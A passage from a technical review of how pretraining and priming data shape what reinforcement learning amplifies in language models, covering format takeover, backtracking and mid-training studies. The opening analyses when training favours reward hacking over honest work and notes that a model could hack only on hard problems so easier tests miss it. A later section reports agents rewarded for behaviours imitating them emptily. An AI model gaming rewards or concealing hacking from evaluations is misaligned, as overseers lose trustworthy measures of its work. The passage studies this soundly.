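When we solve the equations from the first starting point, hacking rises to almost 2%, because it too beats the average early on, then drops below 0.3% as honest work takes over. Honest work reaches 98% after about 60 units of training time, and hacking doesn't catch up until about 2,000. A developer would therefore get an honest model by stopping after 100 units but a hacking one by stopping after 5,000. If the starting probabilities are equal, hacking leads from the outset.

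In this toy model, a good starting model delays hacking but does not prevent it. This follows from Proposition 2.1, because hacking is the only behaviour with the highest reward. When the desired behaviour gets as much reward as the alternatives, the starting model has a lasting effect.

### What random sampling adds

The equations use exact probabilities, but real training estimates each update from a handful of rollouts. Those rollouts usually miss a rare correct answer, and Lochab and colleagues show that its probability then falls as training makes other answers more likely.

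In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that if the base model assigns one correct answer a higher probability than another, reinforcement learning is at least as likely to raise the probability of the first as of the second. They call this selection bias.

Sampling can also make one answer dominate when none starts out likelier than the others. Lochab and colleagues trained a toy model with 20 possible answers, three of them correct, and ran GRPO five times from each of several starting points. When the three correct answers started out equally likely, one still came to dominate in every run, the first answer in three runs and the other two in one run each. A modest difference in the starting model was enough to decide the outcome. When the starting shares among correct answers were 41%, 32% and 27%, the likeliest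 came to dominate in all five runs.

In Geodesic's simulations, the outcome likewise depended on both the starting point and luck. From a symmetric start, runs with small groups of rollouts and large updates ended in widely different mixtures of behaviours, while runs with larger groups and smaller updates ended in more similar ones. In the hacking example, some starting points led to honest work under the exact equations but occasionally to hacking in the simulations, because the model sampled a hack early by chance and training reinforced it. A developer who trains a large model only once can't tell whether its behaviour is typical of that starting model or the result of a few early rollouts.

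Language models lose variety in much the same way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of tasks with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a checker that records which solution a model found. They measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this probability fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three algorithms and five kinds of task. The model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with one of the algorithms.

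To counter this, d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found during training, and trained it on all of them equally often. Both accuracy and variety improved. The reward was unchanged, so this supports the explanation that variety disappears because common solutions get more training. But the experiment measures only how concentrated the answers become, and doesn't establish that the starting model's most common solution usually comes to dominate.

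### When one format takes over

To find out which behaviour wins, researchers need to know what the model learned earlier. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked solutions. Each set has a recognisable format:

- **TinyGSM** has 12.3 million problems with solutions written as short Python functions.
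- **OpenMathInstruct1** has 1.8 million problems with code solutions in a different layout.
- **OpenMathInstruct2** has 14 million problems with solutions in prose.

They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer regardless of its format. Most runs used PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm closely related to GRPO.

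In a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets, TinyGSM's format displaced the other two before the end of the first pass through the training problems. Accuracy rose fastest during this switch. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training, as one would expect if some problems were easier to solve in another format. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved some prose answers, but according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a penalty only opposes the pressure towards a single outcome.

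Reinforcement learning can make one format dominant even when the model initially uses another more often. One 150-million-parameter model saw TinyGSM once and OpenMathInstruct1 four times during pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's format became dominant during reinforcement learning.

This fits the equations if TinyGSM's format was more accurate, as it generally was in models of this size. Suppose TinyGSM's format was right 40% of the time, OpenMathInstruct1's was right 20% of the time, and the remaining answers were never right, giving an average reward of about 0.24. OpenMathInstruct1's format would be below that average, so its logit would fall however common it was. In Geodesic's example, honest work could grow more than the higher-reward hack because failures made up 89% of rollouts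 and kept the average below the reward for either. Here the two formats account for 90% of the answers, so the less accurate one is competing mainly against the more accurate one.

This pattern didn't hold when Zhao and colleagues doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data from four passes to eight. The new starting model used the two formats in similar proportions to the old one, and TinyGSM's was still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1's format came to dominate and overall accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues consider this a failure of reinforcement learning. In both experiments, the same format prevailed under GRPO as under PPO, so one unlucky run probably doesn't explain the result.

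Model size also affected which format came to dominate. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on all three sets, it came to favour prose, although prose was the rarest format at the start and TinyGSM's format was more accurate. The smaller model had settled on TinyGSM's format after pretraining on the same data. They suggest that the larger model is better able to answer correctly in prose, while the smaller one relies on simpler code.

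If so, which format dominates depends partly on how much each can improve. The equations leave this out because they give every behaviour a fixed reward. That is a reasonable approximation in some tasks. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reinforcement learning moved models towards reasoning patterns with higher success rates, while the success rate of each pattern often stayed about the same. The approximation also requires a fixed set of behaviours, so it can't describe the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues' model built by merging steps.

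Differences within a format can also disappear. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM's solutions alone. The model first used two kinds of quotation mark around the description at the top of its programs, but came to use only one during reinforcement learning. The quotation marks don't affect what a program calculates, so a reward-neutral trait seems to have become fixed, which amplification or chance would produce.

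The takeover was much weaker under expert iteration, in which a model generates solutions and then trains to imitate the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues restarted each round from the original pretrained model, using solutions from the latest model, and the formats shifted only modestly. They suggest that the restarts are the reason, which is plausible because a restart undoes the weight changes that would otherwise build up across rounds. But accuracy also improved less than under PPO.

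### When a model matches strategies to problems

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, the model kept two strategies through reinforcement learning and learned when to use each. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and shuffled arithmetic as in their work on combining problems. Some problems give a starting number and a list of operations and ask for the result, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can reason forwards, taking the operations in order, or backwards, undoing them from last to first. Either strategy can solve either kind of problem, but reasoning forwards is much easier when the result is unknown, and reasoning backwards is much easier when the starting number is unknown. To find the starting number by reasoning forwards, for instance, the model has to build an equation and then solve it.

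Krishnamurthy and colleagues made three starting models by supervised training on problems with two to five operations. One was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and the third on both, with the strategy for each problem chosen at random. All three were about 80% accurate on new problems of this length. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives accuracy on these longer problems before and after GRPO.

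| Strategies in the supervised data | All problems | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57% → 58% | 97% → 99% | 11% → 11% |
| Backward only | 25% → 51% | 12% → 12% | 39% → 96% |
| Both | 47% → 96% | 64% → 97% | 27% → 94% |

The models that had learned one strategy stalled at about 50% to 60% accuracy, while the model that had learned both reached at least 95% overall in all three runs. Within about 40 updates, it learned to reason forwards when asked for a result and backwards when asked for a starting number. The one-strategy models never learned the missing strategy. All three models had performed equally well on short problems, so accuracy there would not have shown which one would improve most.

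The gradient explains why the model matches its direction of reasoning to the kind of problem, if the model can have different logits for each kind. Before reinforcement learning, the forward-only model was right on 97% of the longer problems that asked for a result, and the backward-only model on 12%. On problems that asked for the starting number, the forward-only model was right on 11% and the backward-only model on 39%. GRPO compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so it reinforces forward reasoning on the first kind and backward reasoning on the second. If the model couldn't distinguish the two kinds, its updates would depend on the overall averages, which were 57% for forward reasoning and 25% for backward. It would then drift towards forward reasoning on every problem and stall where the forward-only model did.

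Zhao and colleagues probably saw one format take over instead because their training problems were all of one kind. If a single format is best for nearly every grade-school word problem, a model gains little by keeping the others. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' task, no single strategy worked well on every problem, and the wording of each problem showed which strategy it needed.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' other runs support this explanation. They raised the share of training problems that asked for a result from 50% to 75% and then to 90%. The model remained almost perfectly accurate, and the share of rollouts that used forward reasoning matched the share of these problems each time. If the trend continued to 100%, forward reasoning would completely replace backward reasoning, which would look like the takeover Zhao and colleagues observed. A behaviour can therefore become more common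 during training simply because the training problems call for it more often.

The studies also differ in their data and models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' supervised data contained the two strategies in equal amounts for each kind of problem. If the starting model chose between them evenly, fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts would lack one of the strategies, so GRPO could nearly always compare them. Zhao and colleagues' formats were less evenly balanced, and their models were smaller and had trained mostly on mathematics. Neither study varied the mix of problems and the balance of strategies separately, so it isn't clear how rare a strategy can be before the model loses it instead of learning where it works.

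The table also makes Zhao and colleagues' result with the larger model less surprising. Backward reasoning was right on only 39% of the long problems that suited it, and reinforcement learning raised this to 96%. On the problems that didn't suit it, training had no effect. So a strategy's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to its accuracy afterward.

Matching could change the outcome of Geodesic's hacking example, which has only one task. On the 80% of problems that the model can complete honestly, an honest rollout and a hack both score 1. Hacking earns more only on the other 20%. A model that could recognise those problems might learn to hack there and work honestly elsewhere. Its average reward would be as high as if it always hacked, and a test made up of easier problems wouldn't reveal the hacking.

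## Teaching verification and backtracking before reinforcement learning

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, models never learned a direction of reasoning that their supervised data had left out. The same may be true of more general habits, such as checking a result or giving up on an approach that isn't working. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) by teaching a model such habits before reinforcement learning.

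### Two models and a number game

Their experiments use Countdown, the number puzzle on which Yuan and colleagues also tested their model. Players add, subtract, multiply and divide given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Half of the problems had three numbers and half had four. The game requires little mathematical knowledge, but a player usually has to try several combinations and can easily check whether each one reaches the target.

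Gandhi and colleagues compared two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both with the same PPO setup for 250 steps, with four rollouts per prompt, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format. The models started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. By the end of training, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

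To explain the difference, the researchers looked for four behaviours in the models' answers:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result, for example by comparing it with the target.
- **Backtracking:** recognising that an approach has failed and trying another.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the goal, for example by looking for factors of the target.

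GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, counted how often each behaviour occurred in each answer. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times larger. The large Llama model showed more of these behaviours than the small one but still rarely backtracked. As Qwen's accuracy rose during training, it verified and backtracked more often, while the small Llama model did little of either throughout.

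These counts probably miss some checking. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it often tried one combination after another until one worked, without commenting on the failures. The list of behaviours depends on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reuses it to study other models but replaces backward chaining, which was irrelevant to its problems, with enumeration (going through all the possible cases).

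### Priming Llama

The two models differ in far more than these four behaviours, so comparing them can't show what caused the gap. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours directly, with a cold start they call priming. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solve 1,200 Countdown problems in five ways: with backtracking only, with backtracking plus one of the other three behaviours, and with all four. For each set of solutions, they told the model not to use any behaviour the set wasn't meant to contain. They trained on 1,000 solutions from each set, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

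Llama gained substantially more from reinforcement learning after being primed with backtracking, and primed Llama models matched or exceeded the original Qwen. The gain might have come from length alone, since longer answers give a model more room to compute, so the researchers primed Llama with empty reasoning and, separately, with placeholder tokens that made the examples as long as those containing all four behaviours. In both cases Llama finished at about 30% to 35%, roughly where it had finished without priming. Qwen stopped exploring these behaviours after training on empty reasoning, which shows that priming can also remove a habit.

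Another priming set contained all four behaviours but only wrong solutions. Llama did as well with this set as with correct solutions. A wrong solution can still show how to compare a result with the target and start again. Reinforcement learning then rewards the rollouts in which the model does this successfully.

Chen and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such data. But Llama could already do some arithmetic, and the examples taught it to keep searching, so it could reach correct answers that were not in the examples.

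In the model primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. But each of the last two persisted when the priming examples combined it only with backtracking. This may be because these models used both behaviours in nearly every rollout. Training would then have had few rollouts without the less useful behaviour for comparison, so it would have strengthened that behaviour along with backtracking.

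### Adding the behaviours to pretraining text

The priming examples were Countdown solutions, so they might have taught Llama something specific to the game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore looked for the same behaviours in ordinary mathematical text. They had Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger Qwen model, label 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were rare.

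They then sorted OpenWebMath documents into a set that showed the behaviours and a control set that showed hardly any. The same Qwen model rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, about 1/12,000 of Olmo 3's mid-training data. They continued pretraining Llama on one set or the other, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Countdown. Llama performed about as well as Qwen after pretraining on the behaviour-rich text, but after the control text it improved only a little and behaved much like the original Llama.

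This is better evidence for the strong thesis than Shen and colleagues' comparisons between different amounts of text, because the two sets had the same size, format and general subject. But besides starting from different documents, the sets were rewritten differently. The Qwen model had explicit instructions to include the behaviours in the behaviour-rich set, and no such instructions for the control. Some of what Llama learned may therefore have come from the Qwen model, a larger relative of the one it was catching up with. The experiment shows that text containing these behaviours helps, but not that a developer could get the same benefit just by selecting existing web pages.

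### How far the causal claim holds

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours help determine how much a model improves. The priming experiments support this well for Countdown, because changing the examples changed the outcome of the same reinforcement learning. But the evidence comes from two small models and one game. One language model wrote the examples, and another counted the behaviours. The priming controls also contain no reasoning, so they can't show whether backtracking is better than reasoning that goes straight to the answer.

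Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* without having a language model write the examples. For Countdown and Sudoku, they used a program that searches through the possible moves. Each training example followed the path to the solution, with a chosen number of wrong turns added, and returned to the last valid step after each one. They made similar examples for Arc-1D, in which the model has to infer the rule that changes one row of cells into another. The table shows accuracy after supervised training on these examples followed by reinforcement learning.

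| Task | Wrong turns per example | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 91.5% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Arc-1D | 1 | 85.3% | 86.9% | 92.1% |
| Arc-1D | 3 | 82.6% | 84.8% | 91.4% |
| Countdown | 0 | 37.6% | 38.9% | 38.6% |
| Countdown | 1 | 63.0% | 69.7% | 59.4% |
| Countdown | 3 | 44.4% | 32.4% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku | 0 | 9.6% | 14.4% | 11.8% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 23.4% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
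| Sudoku | 5 | 25.2% | 28.9% | 32.1% |
| Sudoku | 10 | 26.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |

In Countdown, including one wrong turn in each example raised the final accuracy of all three models by more than 20 percentage points. The benefit of backtracking therefore doesn't depend on Claude's writing, and direct solutions don't provide it. But three wrong turns helped much less than one, and in Arc-1D any backtracking made the models slightly worse.

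Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracking. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and two of them, Arc-1D and Countdown, were about equally hard for Qwen2.5-3B before further training. It solved 1.8% of the Arc-1D problems and 0.4% of the Countdown problems. The Sudoku results also jump between 0% and 28.9%, which suggests that training was unstable. Still, the experiments show that developers can't assume more backtracking is better.

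Experiments by Cai and colleagues also support the finding about wrong solutions. In a separate set, they primed models with short answers sampled from models they had already trained by reinforcement learning. Wrong answers had much the same effect as right ones on all but one of the tasks where they could compare the two. The examples still have to be attempts at the question, though. When they paired each question in their best backtracking examples with the solution to a different question, later reinforcement learning hardly worked.

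Reinforcement learning can also change a habit the model learned earlier. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), a model learned to solve Countdown problems by imitating records of a systematic search. After training with GRPO, it no longer made the same number of mistakes per problem as that search.

A lack of verification and backtracking may not be the only reason Llama gains little from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics and averaged each version's scores over five tests. The original model's average rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. A version with continued pretraining on FineMath rose from 6.0% to 14.8%, and one also pretrained on mathematical questions with their answers rose from 0.1% to 20.7%. The researchers had not selected any of this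 additional pretraining text for verification or backtracking.

More mathematical text can therefore make reinforcement learning more effective on mathematics tests. But the amount of mathematical text doesn't explain the Countdown result, because the control model was trained on just as much of it. Countdown requires little knowledge and a lot of searching, so the two explanations may apply to different tasks.

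### Does reflection make answers more accurate?

DeepSeek-AI highlighted passages in which R1-Zero stops and reconsiders its reasoning, which it called an "aha moment". Liu and colleagues looked for such self-reflection in base models by giving them 500 mathematics questions and searching the answers with keywords and GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all the models showed it, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. One answer from DeepSeek-V3-Base contains "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

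Reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero than in its base model, so reinforcement learning seems to have amplified an existing behavior. But *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that base models sometimes check their own work already and that reinforcement learning may not make them do it much more often.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether reflection helps R1-Zero. They chose questions on which it had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

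Other studies found even less benefit. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) analysed over a million answers from Qwen and Llama models at different points during GRPO training. The models changed strategy partway through about 6.3% of the answers. These changes did not become more frequent with training, and they seldom improved accuracy. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that most reflections confirmed the answer the model already had. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

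These results are hard to compare with the priming experiments. A model may reflect because it has run into difficulty, in which case answers with reflection would have been less accurate anyway. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro triggered reflection themselves, by prompting a model to reconsider when it was very uncertain, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 8.4 percentage points. Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check, since a model only has to compare a number with the target, whereas checking a step in a proof can be as hard as writing it.

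Occasional checks might also matter a lot even if most reflection achieves nothing. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The two models' preferred next tokens differed at only about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those positions, and sampling from the base model everywhere else, recovered 90.5% of the improvement. In one example, the base model overlooked an overlap between two families of solutions, while the trained model checked for it, but a single example can't establish how many of the important choices involve checking.

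The length of an answer is a poor measure of reflection. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by its length, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than a token in a short wrong answer. Liu and colleagues show that this encourages long wrong answers. They found the same bias in the PPO code of VERL, the software library that Gandhi and colleagues built on, so it may account for some of the increase in the length of Qwen's answers. The bias is unlikely to explain why Qwen became so much more accurate than Llama, which Gandhi and colleagues trained in the same way.

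### Building examples from a model's own attempts

Priming with solutions from Claude might also pass on some of the stronger model's knowledge. Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *SkillFactory* by building the examples almost entirely from what the model itself writes. Their method has three steps:

1. The model attempts each problem 64 times, using four different prompts.
2. It judges whether each attempt is correct, and a program discards the judgements that turn out to be wrong.
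3. The program joins several attempts and judgements into one long example, with linking phrases such as "Let me reconsider", and always ends with a correct attempt.

The resulting examples show the model trying, checking and trying again, even if it has never written such a sequence. Sprague and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 4,000 three-number Countdown problems. They then ran GRPO on another 1,000 such problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tested the model on harder problems with four to six numbers.

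| Supervised examples | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| The model's own correct answers | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Solutions from DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| SkillFactory | 2.8% | 25.1% |

SkillFactory hardly changed accuracy before reinforcement learning but led to the best result afterward. A developer who chose the starting model by its accuracy before reinforcement learning would have picked the one trained on R1's solutions. Reinforcement learning was less effective after training on the model's own correct answers than after no supervised training. The SkillFactory examples also came from the model's own attempts, so their benefit probably came from how SkillFactory arranged those attempts and from the added judgements.

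Larger models gave similar results on the harder Countdown problems. Olmo-3-7B reached 51.1% with reinforcement learning alone, 59.6% when it was first trained on R1's solutions, and 65.3% when it was first trained with SkillFactory. Qwen2.5-7B reached 25.7%, 36.4% and 37.0%, so SkillFactory's advantage over R1's solutions was negligible for that model.

On unrelated tasks, such as multiplication and common-sense questions, solutions from a stronger model such as R1 can be much more useful than SkillFactory. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.8% on these tasks before any of this training. Reinforcement learning on Countdown alone reduced its average to 32.9%, and its score on school arithmetic fell from 80.7% to 5.7%. SkillFactory seems to have preserved the model's existing abilities overall, with an average of 54.1%, while R1's solutions raised the average to 70.1%.

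When Sprague and colleagues left the judgements out of the examples for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its average on these other tasks after reinforcement learning fell from 32.0% to 23.3%. Showing the model the format in its prompt, without any supervised training, gave an average of 25.8%.

### Priming search agents

The habits that help with number puzzles may differ from those that help with other work. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, studied agents that answer questions by searching the web over several steps. They took 500 questions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had not, and used Gemini models to work out why. They identified four behaviours: verifying information across sources, judging which sources are reliable, adapting the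 search to earlier results, and recovering from mistakes.

Their method, Behavior Priming, trains a model on records of Gemini's searches that show all four behaviours, then applies GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. They compared it with training on two other sets of Gemini records, one chosen at random and one containing only records that ended in a correct answer. Each set contained about 20,000 search steps. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's average score on three tests of web search and difficult questions.

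| Supervised examples | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random records | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Records with correct answers | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| Records with all four behaviours | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four behaviours, only correct answers | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four behaviours, only wrong answers | 9.3 | 23.5 |

As in Countdown, examples with wrong answers did no lasting harm if they showed the right behaviours. Behavior Priming helped less on questions that require combining facts from several documents. On these, Qwen scored 65.5 with Behavior Priming and 61.7 with reinforcement learning alone.

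The length of the records may explain part of the effect. Those with all four behaviours averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for those chosen only for correct answers, and those with wrong answers averaged 7.6. The model may therefore have learned to search for longer as well as to search better. Jin and colleagues did not include a control of equally long records without the behaviours. They found that priming with all four behaviours scored 19.7, compared with 17.4 for records selected for verification alone, when each set had 10,000 steps.

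Without priming, reinforcement learning made most of these behaviours rarer. Qwen recovered from a mistake in 39.7% of its searches before training and 11.2% after, and it judged sources in 18.1% before and 9.8% after. An agent can recover only after making a mistake, so a weak model may show this behaviour mostly in searches that fail. Training would then discourage recovery, even though it would help a model that had learned to do it well.

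Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the behaviours directly, adding 0.1 to the reward for each of the four that appeared in a search. The share of searches showing recovery from mistakes rose to 86.5%, and the share showing verification rose to 67.3%, but the model performed worse than with the ordinary reward. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which the model learned to imitate the behaviours without using them to solve the problem.

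## Preparing models for reinforcement learning during mid-training

Gandhi and colleagues changed how Llama responded to reinforcement learning with only 8.3 million tokens of rewritten web pages, but they tested the result on a single number game. To improve a model's mathematics or programming more broadly, developers use far more text, often tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, and usually add it during mid-training. Some choose this text with later training in mind. Singhal and colleagues, for example, describe their NVIDIA recipe as a way to prime base models for agentic post-training. Mid-training can also include text meant to shape a model's values, but the controlled experiments on which data to use, how much and when mostly concern reasoning.

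### A recipe for Llama

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama respond to reinforcement learning as well as Qwen does. They first trained the 3-billion-parameter base versions of both models with GRPO on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen improved on both easy and hard tests, while Llama gained little and got worse at school arithmetic. Llama typically gave a final answer immediately and then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

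To find out what would help, they mid-trained Llama on several different mixes, each for 20 billion tokens, and then ran the same reinforcement learning on each version. The choice of mathematical web pages made a large difference. Llama gained a lot from reinforcement learning after mid-training on a collection called MegaMath-Web-Pro, but it gained little and still repeated itself after mid-training on FineMath. The two versions had scored similarly before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues, who used a different set of tests, found that FineMath helped, so its usefulness remains unsettled.

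Wang and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked solutions. Short solutions didn't improve results after reinforcement learning. Long ones, which can include self-reflection and backtracking, helped a lot but made training unstable, with sudden jumps in answer length and drops in accuracy. Adding 1% of instruction-following examples improved the results with both kinds of solution but didn't stop the instability. Training stayed stable for 400 updates once the researchers used a more detailed prompt and raised the length limit gradually from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

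More mid-training also helped, though tests run before reinforcement learning didn't always show it. In a run of 100 billion tokens, the versions saved after 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same on these tests, but the later version did better after reinforcement learning.

The final recipe has two stages:

1. **200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate**, which sets how much each update changes the weights. About 73% of the text is mathematical web pages, and the rest is general web text, code and a few worked solutions.
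2. **20 billion tokens at a falling learning rate.** The researchers made three copies of the model and trained each on a mix with 30% worked solutions. One copy saw only long solutions, one only short ones, and the third saw one long-solution token for every two from short solutions.

They chose 30% because smaller trials had shown little further benefit at 40%.

On four mathematics tests, the 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 10.6% before mid-training and 21.7% after the first stage. After the second stage, the copy trained on long solutions averaged 23.5%, the one trained on short solutions 25.5%, and the one trained on both 27.3%. After reinforcement learning, the long-solution copy scored highest of the three and roughly matched Qwen2.5-3B. The other two scored slightly lower, especially on hard tests. Among 1-billion-parameter models, however, the long-solution copy did slightly worse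 than the others.

Llama's architecture therefore does not prevent it from learning as well as Qwen. But some of Llama's new ability probably came from the stronger models that wrote the long solutions, and Wang and colleagues leave training without help from such models to future work. Qwen's developers have not published its training data, so the experiment also can't show whether Qwen does well for the same reason.

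### How little exposure is enough

Nobody outside Meta knows exactly what data Llama was trained on before this mid-training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided the problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems. A program first sets how the quantities in a problem depend on one another, then describes them in a setting such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. This let the researchers vary the setting independently of the number of arithmetic operations, which ranged from 2 to 20. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

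In one experiment, the pretraining data consisted almost entirely of zoo problems of every length. School problems appeared only in their simplest form, with two operations, and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Reinforcement learning then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems of all lengths. Models pretrained with 0% or 0.1% school problems failed to learn them, and their reward stayed flat. With 1%, or roughly 100 million tokens, reinforcement learning worked even for school problems with 20 operations. Pass@128 rose by as much as 60 percentage points.

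The model transferred long chains of reasoning from one setting to another where it had seen only short ones, which is good evidence that simple examples can be enough. This fits the earlier experiments in which reinforcement learning combined skills the model already had. It also suggests that developers can prepare a model for a rare subject by training it on basic facts and simple problems, which are much easier to collect than long solutions.

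But 1% is not a general threshold, because the share needed depends on what the examples show. In this experiment 0.1% was useless, but the researchers tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%. In another experiment, 0.1% was enough when the school problems in pretraining had between 2 and 20 operations, like the zoo problems. The model then did well on school problems after reinforcement learning, even when that stage contained none.

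It is also unclear whether larger models need the same share of examples or the same number. One percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be about 60 billion tokens, 600 times as many as in this experiment.

The mix of problems used in reinforcement learning also matters. When simple school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, the model learned little about longer school problems if those made up 1% or less of the reinforcement learning problems. When they made up 10%, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added progressively less.

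A further experiment varied how many fairly hard problems the model saw in pretraining. Reinforcement learning produced the largest gain when about 20% of the data was hard, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With more hard data, the gain shrank but the final score kept rising. A model that has already learned most of what it needs has less left to gain, so the preparation that leads to the largest gain isn't necessarily the one that leads to the best final score.

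### Targeted text or a larger model

This difference between gain and final score matters when reading *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026). They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematical, and ran GRPO on checkpoints saved during pretraining. On school arithmetic, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from checkpoints this early failed, and the reported figures exclude them.

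Reinforcement learning was less effective on competition mathematics, and the researchers tried two remedies. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same text scored higher than the smaller model both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning throughout the smaller model's pretraining made its gain substantially larger. Sampling more rollouts per problem did not change the final result.

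The extra text also required much less additional compute than the larger model. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so 10 billion more tokens increased it by about 20%, while the larger model quadrupled it.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the choice of pretraining data matters more than model size for making reinforcement learning effective. Their results support this for gains in mathematics at this scale. They didn't add 10 billion tokens of general text for comparison, so part of the benefit may come from training on more text, but the small model had already trained on much more data than is usually recommended for its size.

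Targeted data also helps in other subjects. *PRISM* (2026) tested mid-training followed by reinforcement learning on six model families. Adding scientific text to the mathematics and code used in mid-training raised later scores on graduate-level science questions by 17 to 28 percentage points. The average score across six tests rose from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Mid-training contributed 14 to 18 points and reinforcement learning another 8 to 12. Without mid-training, most of the models scored near zero on AIME after reinforcement learning.

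Developers can also guide mid-training with a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning. *ReMiT* (2026) uses such a model as a reference while mid-training on 50 billion tokens of text. Compared with a model that has had only supervised training, the reference model gives much higher probability to words that begin a step of reasoning, such as "First", "But" and "So".

### Early or late

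If reasoning data works equally well in a supervised stage just before reinforcement learning, developers have little reason to put it in pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, a study led by NVIDIA, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model pretrained without such data could catch up later. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. The baseline was trained only on a general mix of web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the tokens came from questions with worked answers, drawn respectively from a large and varied collection, a small collection of long, high-quality solutions, and both.

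All four models then went through supervised training on the high-quality collection. The average scores in the table are not comparable between columns because the tests after supervised training were harder.

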